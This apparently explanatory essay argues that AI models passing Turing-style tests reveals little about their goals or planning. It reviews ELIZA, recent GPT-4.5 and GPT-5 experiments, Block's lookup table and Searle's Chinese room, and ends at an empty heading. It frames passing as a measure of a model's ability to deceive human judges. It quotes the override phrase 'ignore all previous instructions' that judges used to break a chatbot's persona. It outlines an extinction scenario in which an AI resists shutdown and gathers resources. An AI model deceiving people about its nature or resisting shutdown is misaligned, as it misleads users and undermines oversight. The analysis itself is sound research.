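# Why Passing for Human in Conversation Says Little About an AI's Agency, Goals or Planning

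## The imitation game, and what the extinction-risk debate is about

The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed conversation. A human judge exchanges messages with one or two hidden partners and then says which, if any, was the machine. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now pass some versions of it. People who disagree about whether AI could one day wipe out humanity have cited these results to support opposite conclusions. But their disagreement is mostly about an AI's goals, plans and actions, which a test of conversation does not directly measure.

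### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He thought it absurd to settle what "machine" and "think" mean by common usage, since that would amount to running an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator answer correctly. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

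The original benchmark was how often a man could pass for a woman. Later experimenters have mostly used the 50% expected from chance instead. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) returned to the original comparison in *A Rigorous Turing Test* and ran both games.

Turing's sample questions show how much the interrogator can find out. One asks for a sonnet, which the witness declines to write. Another asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after half a minute the witness gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred, as a person might. A third sets a small chess problem, which the witness solves. The interrogator can therefore check any reasoning that fits into a reply, but "cannot demand practical demonstrations", even when witnesses brag about their strength or heroism. Turing left action out on purpose, so that nobody would mark a machine down for lacking human skin or a human voice. This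 exclusion is sensible in a test of thinking, but it removes most of the evidence about what a machine would do in the world.

Under Turing's proposal, a machine that does well in the imitation game can think, but one that does badly may be able to think too. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes doing well as a sufficient but not necessary condition for thinking, and therefore not a definition of it.

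The rules of the imitation game give player A the goal of making C choose wrongly. But the score depends only on C's choice, and C can choose wrongly whether or not A is trying to cause the mistake. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) describes the challenge as slipping from deliberate impersonation into mere indistinguishability in the judge's eyes. Gonçalves thinks that current models pass, but that passing does not show they are capable of conscious deception.

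Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage (roughly 125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The organisers of a 2014 event used this prediction as a pass mark and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had met it. Temtsin and colleagues call that a misreading, and *Who are you?* (2026) also treats the figure as a prediction separate from the test's criterion, though Proudfoot notes that several accounts still score the game by it. In a 1952 BBC discussion, which Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing expected it to take at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance in a harder version with no questions barred.

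The same broadcast introduced a second format, in which members of a jury question a single hidden player who may be a human or a machine. This is the two-party test, and the 1950 game, with two hidden players at once, is the three-party test. In a two-party test, a suspicious juror can answer "machine" every time, which catches every machine but misjudges every human. Turing saw that jurors might do this to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. A three-party judge has to pick exactly one player as the human, so the judge can't call both machines, and one who can't tell them apart will be right half the time. However, the judge has to divide the time between two conversations, and the result also depends on how human the human player seems.

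### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s, a program with no learning and hardly any knowledge was already persuading some users that it was human. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the program, which ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and played a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's remarks. In the sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program prints "Your boyfriend made you come here".

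Anyone can trace how the program produced this reply, because Weizenbaum printed the whole script as an appendix. The program reads the sentence from left to right. When it reaches the comma without finding a keyword, it discards "Well". It then finds the keyword "my" and swaps it for "your"; further along it swaps "me" for "you". Each keyword has a list of templates. The first template for "my" needs a word that the script labels as family, such as "mother". "Boyfriend" has no such label, so the match fails. The second template accepts any text containing "your" and splits it into the text before that word, the word itself, and the text after it. The program then applies a rule that prints "your" followed by the third piece. The next time this template matches, the program uses another rule in the list, which puts "why do you say" in front, so that it doesn't just echo the user every time.

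More strikingly, twelve messages later the user types "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that the boyfriend made the user come here. Because "my" was the top keyword in the earlier sentence, the program had made a second, altered copy of that sentence and stored it. "Bullies" contains no keyword, and in that situation the program can print the oldest stored line. The question reads as though a therapist had held on to a suspicion until the right moment to raise it, but the program had no suspicion and didn't choose the moment.

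Weizenbaum's explanation was that readers supply the purpose and insight behind ELIZA's replies themselves. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, although, unlike Turing's judges, they weren't comparing it with a real person and trying to identify the machine. Weizenbaum later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" after very short exposure to the program (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur*).

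This is the source of the term *ELIZA effect*, which refers to people's tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its replies seem human. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) traces the term to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and argues that ChatGPT's way of talking encourages the effect. People attribute purposes to things as easily as feelings. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) connects the effect with a wider habit of seeing agency in mountains, rivers and thunderstorms. The habit isn't always mistaken, since people also apply it to one another and are usually right, but it takes very little to create the impression of a mind with purposes.

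### What a language model does when it replies

A language model learns the statistical patterns of human language to predict the next word, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next in a text, rather than drawing on a list of templates. The surrounding software picks a word or fragment, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a reply. The probabilities come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusted billions of internal numbers to make the actual continuations of a vast body of writing more probable. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's preferences between answers.

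During a chat, the model's input includes the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. This lets it respond to what the user wrote twelve messages ago about a boyfriend, even though nobody wrote a rule for that topic.

Saying that a language model predicts the next word accurately describes its output and much of its training, but doesn't specify what kind of computation produces the prediction. Predicting the next word of a detective story might require only imitating the style, or might require working out who committed the crime.

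A *persona prompt* uses the same mechanism. It is a set of written instructions, placed before the conversation, about which human character to play and how that person writes. A chat with a shy, slangy young person who spends a lot of time online is likely to continue differently from a chat with a helpful assistant, so the model's replies change too. The best-known recent three-party test used roughly that character, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The experimenters chose the character and wrote the instructions, so the decision to pass for human and a good part of the method came from them.

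### Agency, goals and plans

Being an agent, having goals and making plans are easily confused but different, and even in ordinary cases something can do one without another.

*Agency* is the capacity to choose actions that change the world in pursuit of an objective, and it comes in degrees. *Goal-directedness* is the extent to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome. *Planning* is choosing steps based on their expected later consequences and revising them when circumstances change.

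A thermostat set to 20 degrees has almost no agency, since it can only turn the heating on or off. But it uses all of that ability to hold the room at 20 degrees, so within its limits it is about as goal-directed as anything could be. It does no planning, because it responds only to the current temperature and does not predict tonight's frost.

A chess engine is nearly the opposite case. It searches through long sequences of moves and replies, chooses its move based on where they lead, and searches again if the opponent plays a different reply. This is planning, and the engine does it better than any human can at the board. But its only actions are chess moves, so if someone closes the program while it is winning, it does nothing to stop them.

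Suppose two sisters have each booked a train to a wedding in Lisbon, and a strike stops the trains. One spends the evening working out a route by ferry and night coach, and arrives an hour before the ceremony. The other has worked out the same connections and can afford them, but she stays at home because it's raining. Both sisters have a great deal of agency and can plan, but only the first was strongly goal-directed about getting to the wedding.

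Agency, goals and planning have no fixed relation to conversational ability. A thermostat regulates temperature and a chess engine plans moves toward a win, but neither could answer a question in Turing's game. ELIZA convinced some of its users that it understood them, though it was not working toward any outcome in the world.

### The claim about extinction

The extinction-risk claim discussed here is that AI systems far more capable than people could come to pursue goals that people do not share. Whatever its goals, such a system would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, and humanity might not survive if it succeeded. Theorists of AI risk therefore think the danger lies in how strongly a system can steer the world towards an outcome, which they call optimization power.

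The best-known public form of the worry is a one-sentence statement published on May 30, 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that, according to its preamble, the statement was meant to open up discussion of risks that people found difficult to voice. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone could have signed it while thinking of a runaway system or of a terrorist with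 an AI-designed virus. The press release makes clear that the concern is with advanced future systems, so a conversation with a present-day chatbot could bear on it only indirectly.

Two inferences connect the test with the claim. The first is that a machine that passes is dangerous, because people have goals and make plans, so a machine whose conversation is indistinguishable from a person's probably has goals and makes plans too. The second is that the machine is not dangerous because it only imitates. On this view, its talk of wants and intentions copies the talk of people who have them, and the machine itself has none.

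ELIZA is an obvious problem for the first inference, since the impression of purpose came from the reader. It is also a large part of why the second is attractive. Weizenbaum observed that once someone explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away", and anyone can read ELIZA's script to the end and confirm that it contains no aims. A language model has no such script. It runs on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand, and we can't work out what those numbers compute just from knowing that the model learned by imitating people.

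## What a judge's verdict measures

Much of the evidence about a language model's aims therefore has to come from its behaviour. In a Turing test, that behaviour is a few minutes of typed chat, which a judge uses to choose between two players. The experiment behind the 73% figure illustrates what goes into that choice. Jones and Bergen (2026) describe it in full in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* and add a longer follow-up missing from their March 2025 preprint.

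### One game, from first message to verdict

Participants wait in an online lobby until the software pairs them up. One member of each pair becomes the judge and the other the human witness, and the software then picks a machine as the second witness. The judge sees a split screen that looks like an ordinary messaging app, with one conversation on each side. The judge must write first in both conversations, and after that players can send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The software briefly delays the machine's replies, depending on message length, so that typing speed is less of a giveaway. Neither witness can see the other's conversation.

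Suppose the judge opens by asking both witnesses what they are up to today. The human witness, a psychology student earning course credit, writes that she is putting off an essay. The model, if it has a persona prompt, gives a short, slangy reply. The judge follows up, perhaps by asking where to get lunch on campus. The chat closes after five minutes at most. The judge picks one witness as the human, moves a slider to show their confidence, and types a reason. Then the next round begins, and nobody tells the judge whether the choice was right.

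Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, aged 21 on average, and then repeated the experiment with 158 people, aged 39 on average, from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human witness. The two groups produced 1,023 usable games, with a median length of 8 messages over 4.2 minutes. The judge wrote about half of the messages, so a typical machine had to write about four, which came to at most 1,200 characters, or less than a page.

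The table gives each machine's *win rate*, the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. Llama 3.1 is a Meta model, and GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model than GPT-4.5.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 74 of 107 | 111 of 147 | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 with persona prompt | 49 of 108 | 90 of 139 | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
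| Llama 3.1 without persona prompt | 14 of 53 | 33 of 70 | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona prompt | 18 of 65 | 32 of 76 | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 | 20 of 73 | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o without persona prompt | 9 of 54 | 18 of 71 | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

A machine could reach 50% by being convincing, but it could also reach 50% if the judges were clicking at random. ELIZA was in the experiment to rule out the second explanation. Judges picked it over a real person as the human in fewer than a quarter of games, so they could spot a machine and usually tried to. Random clicking also can't explain GPT-4.5's result with the persona prompt, which was significantly above 50% in both groups and so shows that judges systematically preferred it to the real person.

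### The same model with and without a persona

The prompt without a persona still included a notice that the model was about to take part in a Turing test, followed by the instruction "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also included the instructions given to human witnesses, details of the chat interface, recent news that the model could not have learned in training, and some local knowledge, such as the psychology department's current courses. The persona prompt added the shy, slangy young character.

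The experimenters gave GPT-4.5 the goal of passing for human in both conditions, but they told it how in only one, by giving it a character to play. It won 73% of its games with the character and about 36% without it.

The model's weights, its internal numbers, were the same in both conditions, so any ability to plan or lasting goal it had from training was present in all 395 games. Yet judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in one condition and 36% in the other. If the 73% is a sign that the model has humanlike goals, then the 36% is a sign that the same model doesn't. The extra instructions mainly changed how it wrote.

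The reversal was clearest among the students, who picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 28% of games without the persona and 69% with it. Prolific participants picked it 42% of the time without the persona, which is not significantly below chance, so they may have had trouble telling it from a person even then. But overall, the persona prompt made a significant difference for both GPT-4.5 and Llama.

GPT-4.5's low score without the persona doesn't necessarily show that it lacked an ability, because instructions can bring out an ability that would otherwise go unused. Jones and Bergen similarly argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the pass. They point out that all AI systems, including ELIZA, need programming or instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This seems right as a defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but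 it doesn't support inferring goals or plans from the pass, because what the prompt brought out was the ability to write like a particular sort of young person.

The comparison contains a little evidence about planning, and it is against the alarming conclusion. A large part of planning is working out how to reach a stated goal. When GPT-4.5 was given the goal but no method, it usually failed to find a method that worked. In a Newswav report, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may have less of "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Jones and Bergen had worked that out beforehand by trying five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study and keeping the prompt and the two models that did best.

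This is weak evidence, though. Developers train chat models to write like a helpful assistant, so GPT-4.5 might have slipped back into that style even if it could predict that the style would give it away. GPT-4.5 also dates from early 2025, and later models may be much better at inventing a character for themselves. The follow-up with GPT-5 did not test this, because it did not include a version without the persona.

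By contrast, ELIZA and GPT-4o are very different systems that got almost the same result. GPT-4o can write working code and explain a tax form, while ELIZA rearranges the user's sentences. Judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23.3% of games and GPT-4o in 21.6%, a difference well within the range of chance. Even GPT-4.5 without its persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges. Some judges chose ELIZA because it didn't behave like the chatbots they knew (one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude"), not because they thought it understood them.

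### What the judges asked, and why they decided as they did

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into types, and a single game could include several. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day, job or personal details. In 50%, they asked about social and emotional qualities, such as opinions, humour, feelings and experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and in 13% they tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, a type that would include Turing's sample questions about arithmetic and chess.

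Judges who asked popular questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least accurate, probably because a model's training text is full of descriptions of things like falling in love or feeling the wind. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried to make the chatbot drop its assigned role with a line like "ignore all previous instructions", but few did either. These tactics may not have been especially good themselves, as skilful judges may just have happened to favour them.

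The reasons judges typed after their verdicts were mostly about manner too. The largest group, 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase that felt human. Another 23% concerned conversational flow, including whether a witness kept dodging questions. Many judges could only report a gut feeling.

Accurate verdicts were more often based on how directly a witness handled questions, or on something the witness did not know. One judge chose correctly because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". A modern model may therefore lose the game by showing what it can do. A witness that correctly explains an obscure point of chemistry in two seconds shows more ability than one that replies "lol no idea", but it is also easier to identify. A model with a high win rate may just as easily have hidden its ability as shown it, and the verdicts alone don't indicate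 which.

Jones and Bergen accept that this attention to style somewhat supports the suspicion that models pass by using superficial tricks. But they argue that such tricks can't be the whole explanation, because to reach 50%, a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with.

Judges compare the two witnesses only on what they happen to ask about, not on everything that matters, which weakens that reply. If a judge asks only about weekend plans, the human has no chance to show anything the machine lacks, and the machine can get an even chance by matching the human's style. The ELIZA games show that most judges notice when a witness can't follow a conversation at all, but not that they would notice a difference in something they never asked about.

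On Jones and Bergen's interpretation, a machine can be "more human than a human" because judges have no direct measure of humanness and rely on their ideas of how people and AI write. GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of human writing, or departed from their idea of AI writing, better than many real people did. The human witnesses were being themselves, and they might have done as well as the model if someone had told them to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old. Judges' ideas of AI writing can also change quickly, so a style that passes this year may give a model away next year even if the model stays the same.

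A witness needs only a little planning to win over four short messages. It has to stay consistent, so a witness that mentions a sister in its second message should not claim to be an only child in its fourth. A clever witness might also avoid subjects that could expose it. But the model receives the whole conversation again each time it replies, so it does not need to carry a plan from one message to the next.

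The game also gives the model almost no chance to carry out a plan with several steps in the world. The model cannot start a conversation. It receives only its instructions and the messages so far, and it can produce only the next message. It doesn't have to obtain anything, get past a locked door, or deal with a delivery that hasn't arrived after three days. The judge decides after the last message, so the model never has to respond to the verdict.

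Suppose a judge had asked the two sisters with tickets for the wedding in Lisbon how to get there during the train strike. Both would have described the ferry and the night coach, and their answers would have been equally human and competent. The judge could not have told which sister was going to set off.

The game does directly test a model's effect on one part of the world, the judge's beliefs. Jones and Bergen describe it as a measure of a model's ability to deceive people. That ability matters for fraud and online manipulation however the model works internally, because a fraudster can supply the purpose and the plan and needs the model only to be convincing.

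### Longer games and harder tests

The machines might pass as human less often in conversations longer than five minutes, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. They analysed 396 games with 205 people from Prolific, and the typical conversation had 22 messages, up from 8.

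Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59.3%). If they had been guessing at random, a result at least that far from 50% would occur in only about two of every hundred experiments (P = 0.023). Correcting for testing several hypotheses raises the P value to 0.05, the conventional threshold, so the paper calls the result marginally significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judges could not identify the human than that they preferred the machine. Judges picked Llama in 84 of 151 games (55.6%), which is not significantly different from chance, and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (16.8%).

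The model changed along with the length of the games, so the extra time may not explain the drop from 73% to 59%. Llama allows a fairer comparison because it had the same prompt and judges from the same website at both lengths. It won 65% of its five-minute games and 56% of its fifteen-minute ones. Longer questioning may help judges a little, but with samples of this size the nine-point gap could also be luck. Within the longer games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

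An earlier model, GPT-4-Turbo, failed a stricter test. Temtsin and colleagues ran three-player games without a time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. They concluded that claims that AI had passed the Turing test came from tests that did not follow Turing's instructions.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the later GPT-4o also did badly in the San Diego games when it had no persona. The experiments differed in the model, the instructions, the time allowed and the judges, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. But a pass is hard to treat as a fact about the machine itself when the outcome depends so heavily on conditions outside it.

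The largest recent study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (preprint, September 2025), shows the same thing within a single project. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 72,191 judgements from 1,916 human judges and 10 automated ones across six tasks, including chatting, captioning photographs and naming colours. According to a Russian news report, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), the journal version appeared in Nature Human Behaviour on 26 October 2026.

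In the main conversation task, judges read finished conversations and labelled the speakers, without talking to anyone themselves. They correctly identified 66% of human contributions but only 47% of machine contributions, so they mistook more than half of the machine contributions for human ones. BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Facebook, was one of the most convincing. When two copies of AI systems talked to each other, judges labelled BlenderBot human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they labelled conversations between two real people human (64%). BlenderBot imitated people somewhat better than the more capable ChatGPT-3.5 did.

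Zhang and colleagues also compared imitation with ordinary measures of quality and found little connection. The comparison used photo captions, where standard scores exist, so it doesn't directly cover reasoning or planning. But a program can imitate people perfectly and still be wrong, for example by answering "wolf" when shown a half-hidden dog that most people take for a wolf.

In one non-language task, judges watched a sequence of dots tracing eye movements across a picture and had to say whether a person or a program had produced them. The best program passed for human 57% of the time. It predicts where people look, and no one would think it has goals. The judges were poor at this task, and were right only half the time when the experimenters laid the same eye movements over different pictures. But poor judging makes a program more likely to pass any Turing-style test, including one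 based on conversation.

The result changed when judges could ask their own questions. In a live version on a mobile phone app, each judge questioned one person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and every judge identified the machine. Antipov reports that there were only ten such conversations. If judges were right only 75% of the time, they would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen, so the perfect score is less decisive than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues also give some mundane reasons for it: GPT-3.5 sometimes identified itself as an AI when refusing a question, and its typing speed and message lengths looked unnatural.

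The experimenters then tried Llama 3 with its safeguards switched off, in 188 trials with 28 people, and the judges were no longer always right. As with the persona prompt, much of the change may have come from removing some of the signs that help people recognise a chatbot, though here the experimenters had also changed the model. Judges in these live games got better as the conversation went on, unlike those in the 15-minute games in San Diego.

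Simple statistical programs were often better judges than people. One program recognised machine writing 67% of the time from a single sentence of a conversation, compared with 47% for people who had read the whole exchange. The program most easily caught BlenderBot, the system people found hardest to catch. Whether a system is indistinguishable from a person therefore always depends on the kind of judge, and here the people missed differences that were in the text.

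Better judges might identify more machines. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were more accurate than other people at recognising machine-written text but no better at recognising text by humans. In San Diego, however, people who said they knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. Jones and Bergen suggest games of an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, payment for correct answers, and practice with feedback. Zhang's team tried brief practice with feedback, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

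An hour with a determined expert would test ability much more thoroughly. The expert could teach both witnesses an invented board game and play it against them, which would require them to plan their moves. Or the expert could ask for a plan for moving house on a small budget, wait twenty minutes, and mention that the van is no longer available. A witness that revised the plan sensibly, and kept the requirement that the piano go before the sofa, would give decent evidence that it can plan when someone asks it to.

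Even then, the expert would have set every task, and the witness would only have had to write about it. The expert could not find out whether the witness would start anything unprompted or keep working towards a goal after the conversation had moved on, or what it would do if left alone for a week with a bank account.

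## What a system needs inside it to produce humanlike text

The expert with an hour to spend might argue, without watching what the witness does over a week, that nothing could talk like that unless it had goals and made plans. Philosophers have attacked this kind of inference for more than forty years by describing systems that would produce the same conversation in a very different way. People often cite these examples together, but they are meant to support different conclusions. Some are meant to show that a system doesn't understand what it says or isn't conscious, but only an argument that it can't plan would tell us much about what it can do.

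### Block's lookup table

The simplest example is a machine with every answer written down in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep the ones in which the second speaker is sensible throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

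Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", where intelligence means having any thought or reason at all. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine with a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Jones needs to know almost nothing about chess to seem to play brilliantly.

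Block says that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents helped form it. So his example doesn't show that the intelligence of every program belongs to its programmers.

Block's machine does no planning during the conversation, because the programmers did it all beforehand, but this makes no difference to what it can do. Block extends the example to a robot whose table covers everything it could see and hear, and argues that this robot could have every behavioural capacity that people have. If it were in the two sisters' place during the train strike, it could find its way to Lisbon by ferry and night coach. If the programmers had filled the table with a ruthless person's responses, the robot would be as dangerous to anyone who met it as that person, even if Block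 is right that it has no thoughts.

Some philosophers and computer scientists reject Block's verdict on the lookup table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody would have to write the replies. If researchers had a working computer model of a mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into an equivalent table. Anyone who credited the original program with mental states should then credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. McDermott and Block agree about what the table would type, so their dispute seems unlikely to affect anyone the machine dealt with.

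### How big the table would have to be

Block considers the objection that the table would be impossibly large. An hour of conversation might contain 100 sentences, with perhaps 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each. That makes 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*. This seems a fair defence of the conceptual point, but an example that only has to be logically possible doesn't show what is likely to be inside a machine that somebody has built.

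The size of the table matters a lot for a real machine. Judges in the five-minute San Diego games typically wrote about four messages. Suppose each message has 40 characters, about the length of "what do you usually do on the weekends?" Most 40-character strings are gibberish no judge would type, so the number of plausible messages depends on how predictable English is.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is by having people guess each character of a text in turn until they got it right. In one passage, the guesser got 79 of 102 characters right on the first try. Writing down how many guesses each character took gives a list of numbers that are mostly ones. An imaginary identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the passage from this list, so the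 list contains all of the passage's information. Because most of the numbers are ones, a code can record them very compactly.

From the frequencies of these numbers, Shannon calculated that a reader who knows the previous 100 letters needs between 0.6 and 1.3 bits to identify the next one. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so identifying a text that contains *n* bits is as hard as picking the right one from 2^*n* equally likely texts. Shannon's round figure for ordinary literary English was one bit per letter. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that a 1978 study using a gambling method put the upper bound at 1.25, close to Shannon's 1.3.

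At one bit per character, the judge's four messages contain 160 bits, which allows 2^160, or about 10^48, different histories. The machine's replies don't add to this number. As McDermott points out, if a table has one reply for each situation, the machine can look up its reply using only the judge's messages, since they determine all its earlier replies.

The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The table below compares this count with the number of histories at Shannon's round figure and at both of his bounds.

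| Bits per character | Bits in four messages | Possible histories | Histories per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 96 | about 8 × 10^28 | about 2 × 10^17 |
| 1.0 | 160 | about 1.5 × 10^48 | about 4 × 10^36 |
| 1.3 | 208 | about 4 × 10^62 | about 10^51 |

Even on the lowest estimate, each parameter would have to hold the replies to 200 million billion different histories. If each parameter could store one whole reply, which is a generous assumption, the model would still run out of parameters during the judge's first message. At one bit per character, there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-character messages, nearly three times the number of parameters.

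The true numbers are probably even larger, because a guesser partway through a 40-character message has much less context than someone who has read 100 letters of a book. But some messages are more likely than others. Many judges start with "hi, how are you", so a small table could handle the first line or two of many games. It would fail soon afterwards, when the judge typed something that wasn't in it.

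Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a table the size of the universe would last. Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of histories, so the length of the test grows only with the logarithm of the storage:

T = log₂(S) / β

Here S is the number of bits the store can hold and β is the number of bits per second in the judge's side of the conversation. Shieber assumes a store the size of the universe with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10^-35 metres, which gives an S of roughly 5 × 10^183. A judge speaking 200 words a minute, at five bits a word, produces 16.7 bits per second, so the table covers only 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as wide would add about half a second. Allowing for the time a signal takes to travel through the store reduces the 37 seconds to 27. At a more realistic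 density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile covers less than six seconds.

Shieber concludes in the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorising machine could pass a test of only a few seconds, "which is no Turing Test at all". This doesn't quite hold for the San Diego games, because typed chat contains much less information per second than speech. On Shieber's assumptions, the universe could hold a table covering about 610 bits of input from the judge, and the four short messages contain only 160. But at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, storing even one bit for each possible sequence of messages would take about a thousand times the volume of the Sun.

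A language model therefore can't get through a conversation on stored replies alone, although it may well have memorised particular phrases and passages. It must have some general procedure for replying to new messages, but that procedure could be almost anything. ELIZA's rule for turning "my" into "your" is also a general procedure, and it takes up hardly any space.

Block also suggests a smaller machine, with relatively few stored trees and some tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. ELIZA's 23% in San Diego suggests that tricks alone can sometimes make a program pass for human. Modern models pass much more often, so their procedures must be much richer. But a richer procedure might consist mainly of detailed knowledge of how a certain sort of person answers a certain sort of remark, or it might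 involve working out what the other speaker is trying to achieve.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no procedure of this kind, however rich, would be enough for understanding. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for choosing which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he passes out answers. The story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle follows the rules and passes out the Chinese for "no", although this isn't stated in the story. He gives answers as good as a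 native speaker's without understanding any of them.

Critics usually object that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, rules included, understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that a second system inside his head understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle says this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in the second system is that it gives the right answers. The defender could reply that Searle also begs the question by assuming that following rules can never amount to understanding, so the argument tends not to change people's minds.

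Whether Searle's room understands Chinese hardly matters for predicting what a system will do. Searle denies that it does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that thirty years later he put the conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, the way thoughts are about things. Everyone agrees that the room's answers are correct. Suppose the notes are orders to a shipping company, and the rules require Searle to compare several routes before answering and to switch when a port closes. He could follow these rules without knowing they were about ships, and the cargo would still arrive. A set of rules can therefore include planning even if the person following them doesn't know what they are for.

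In 2014 Searle applied the same idea to extinction risk in a review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI far more capable than people. He wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published in 2015 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a non-profit that works on AI risk). Searle argued that a machine can't be malicious without consciousness, so we needn't fear machines that decide by themselves to kill us. MIRI replied that Bostrom was not worried about malice and was most interested in a scenario where a machine, conscious or not, becomes very good at finding sequences of actions that lead to outcomes it ranks highly.

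This reply seems right. Searle himself grants in the review that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious. The same seems true of a computer that plans its way to an outcome people don't want, and calling its motives unreal wouldn't make the plan less likely to work.

### The octopus and the parrot

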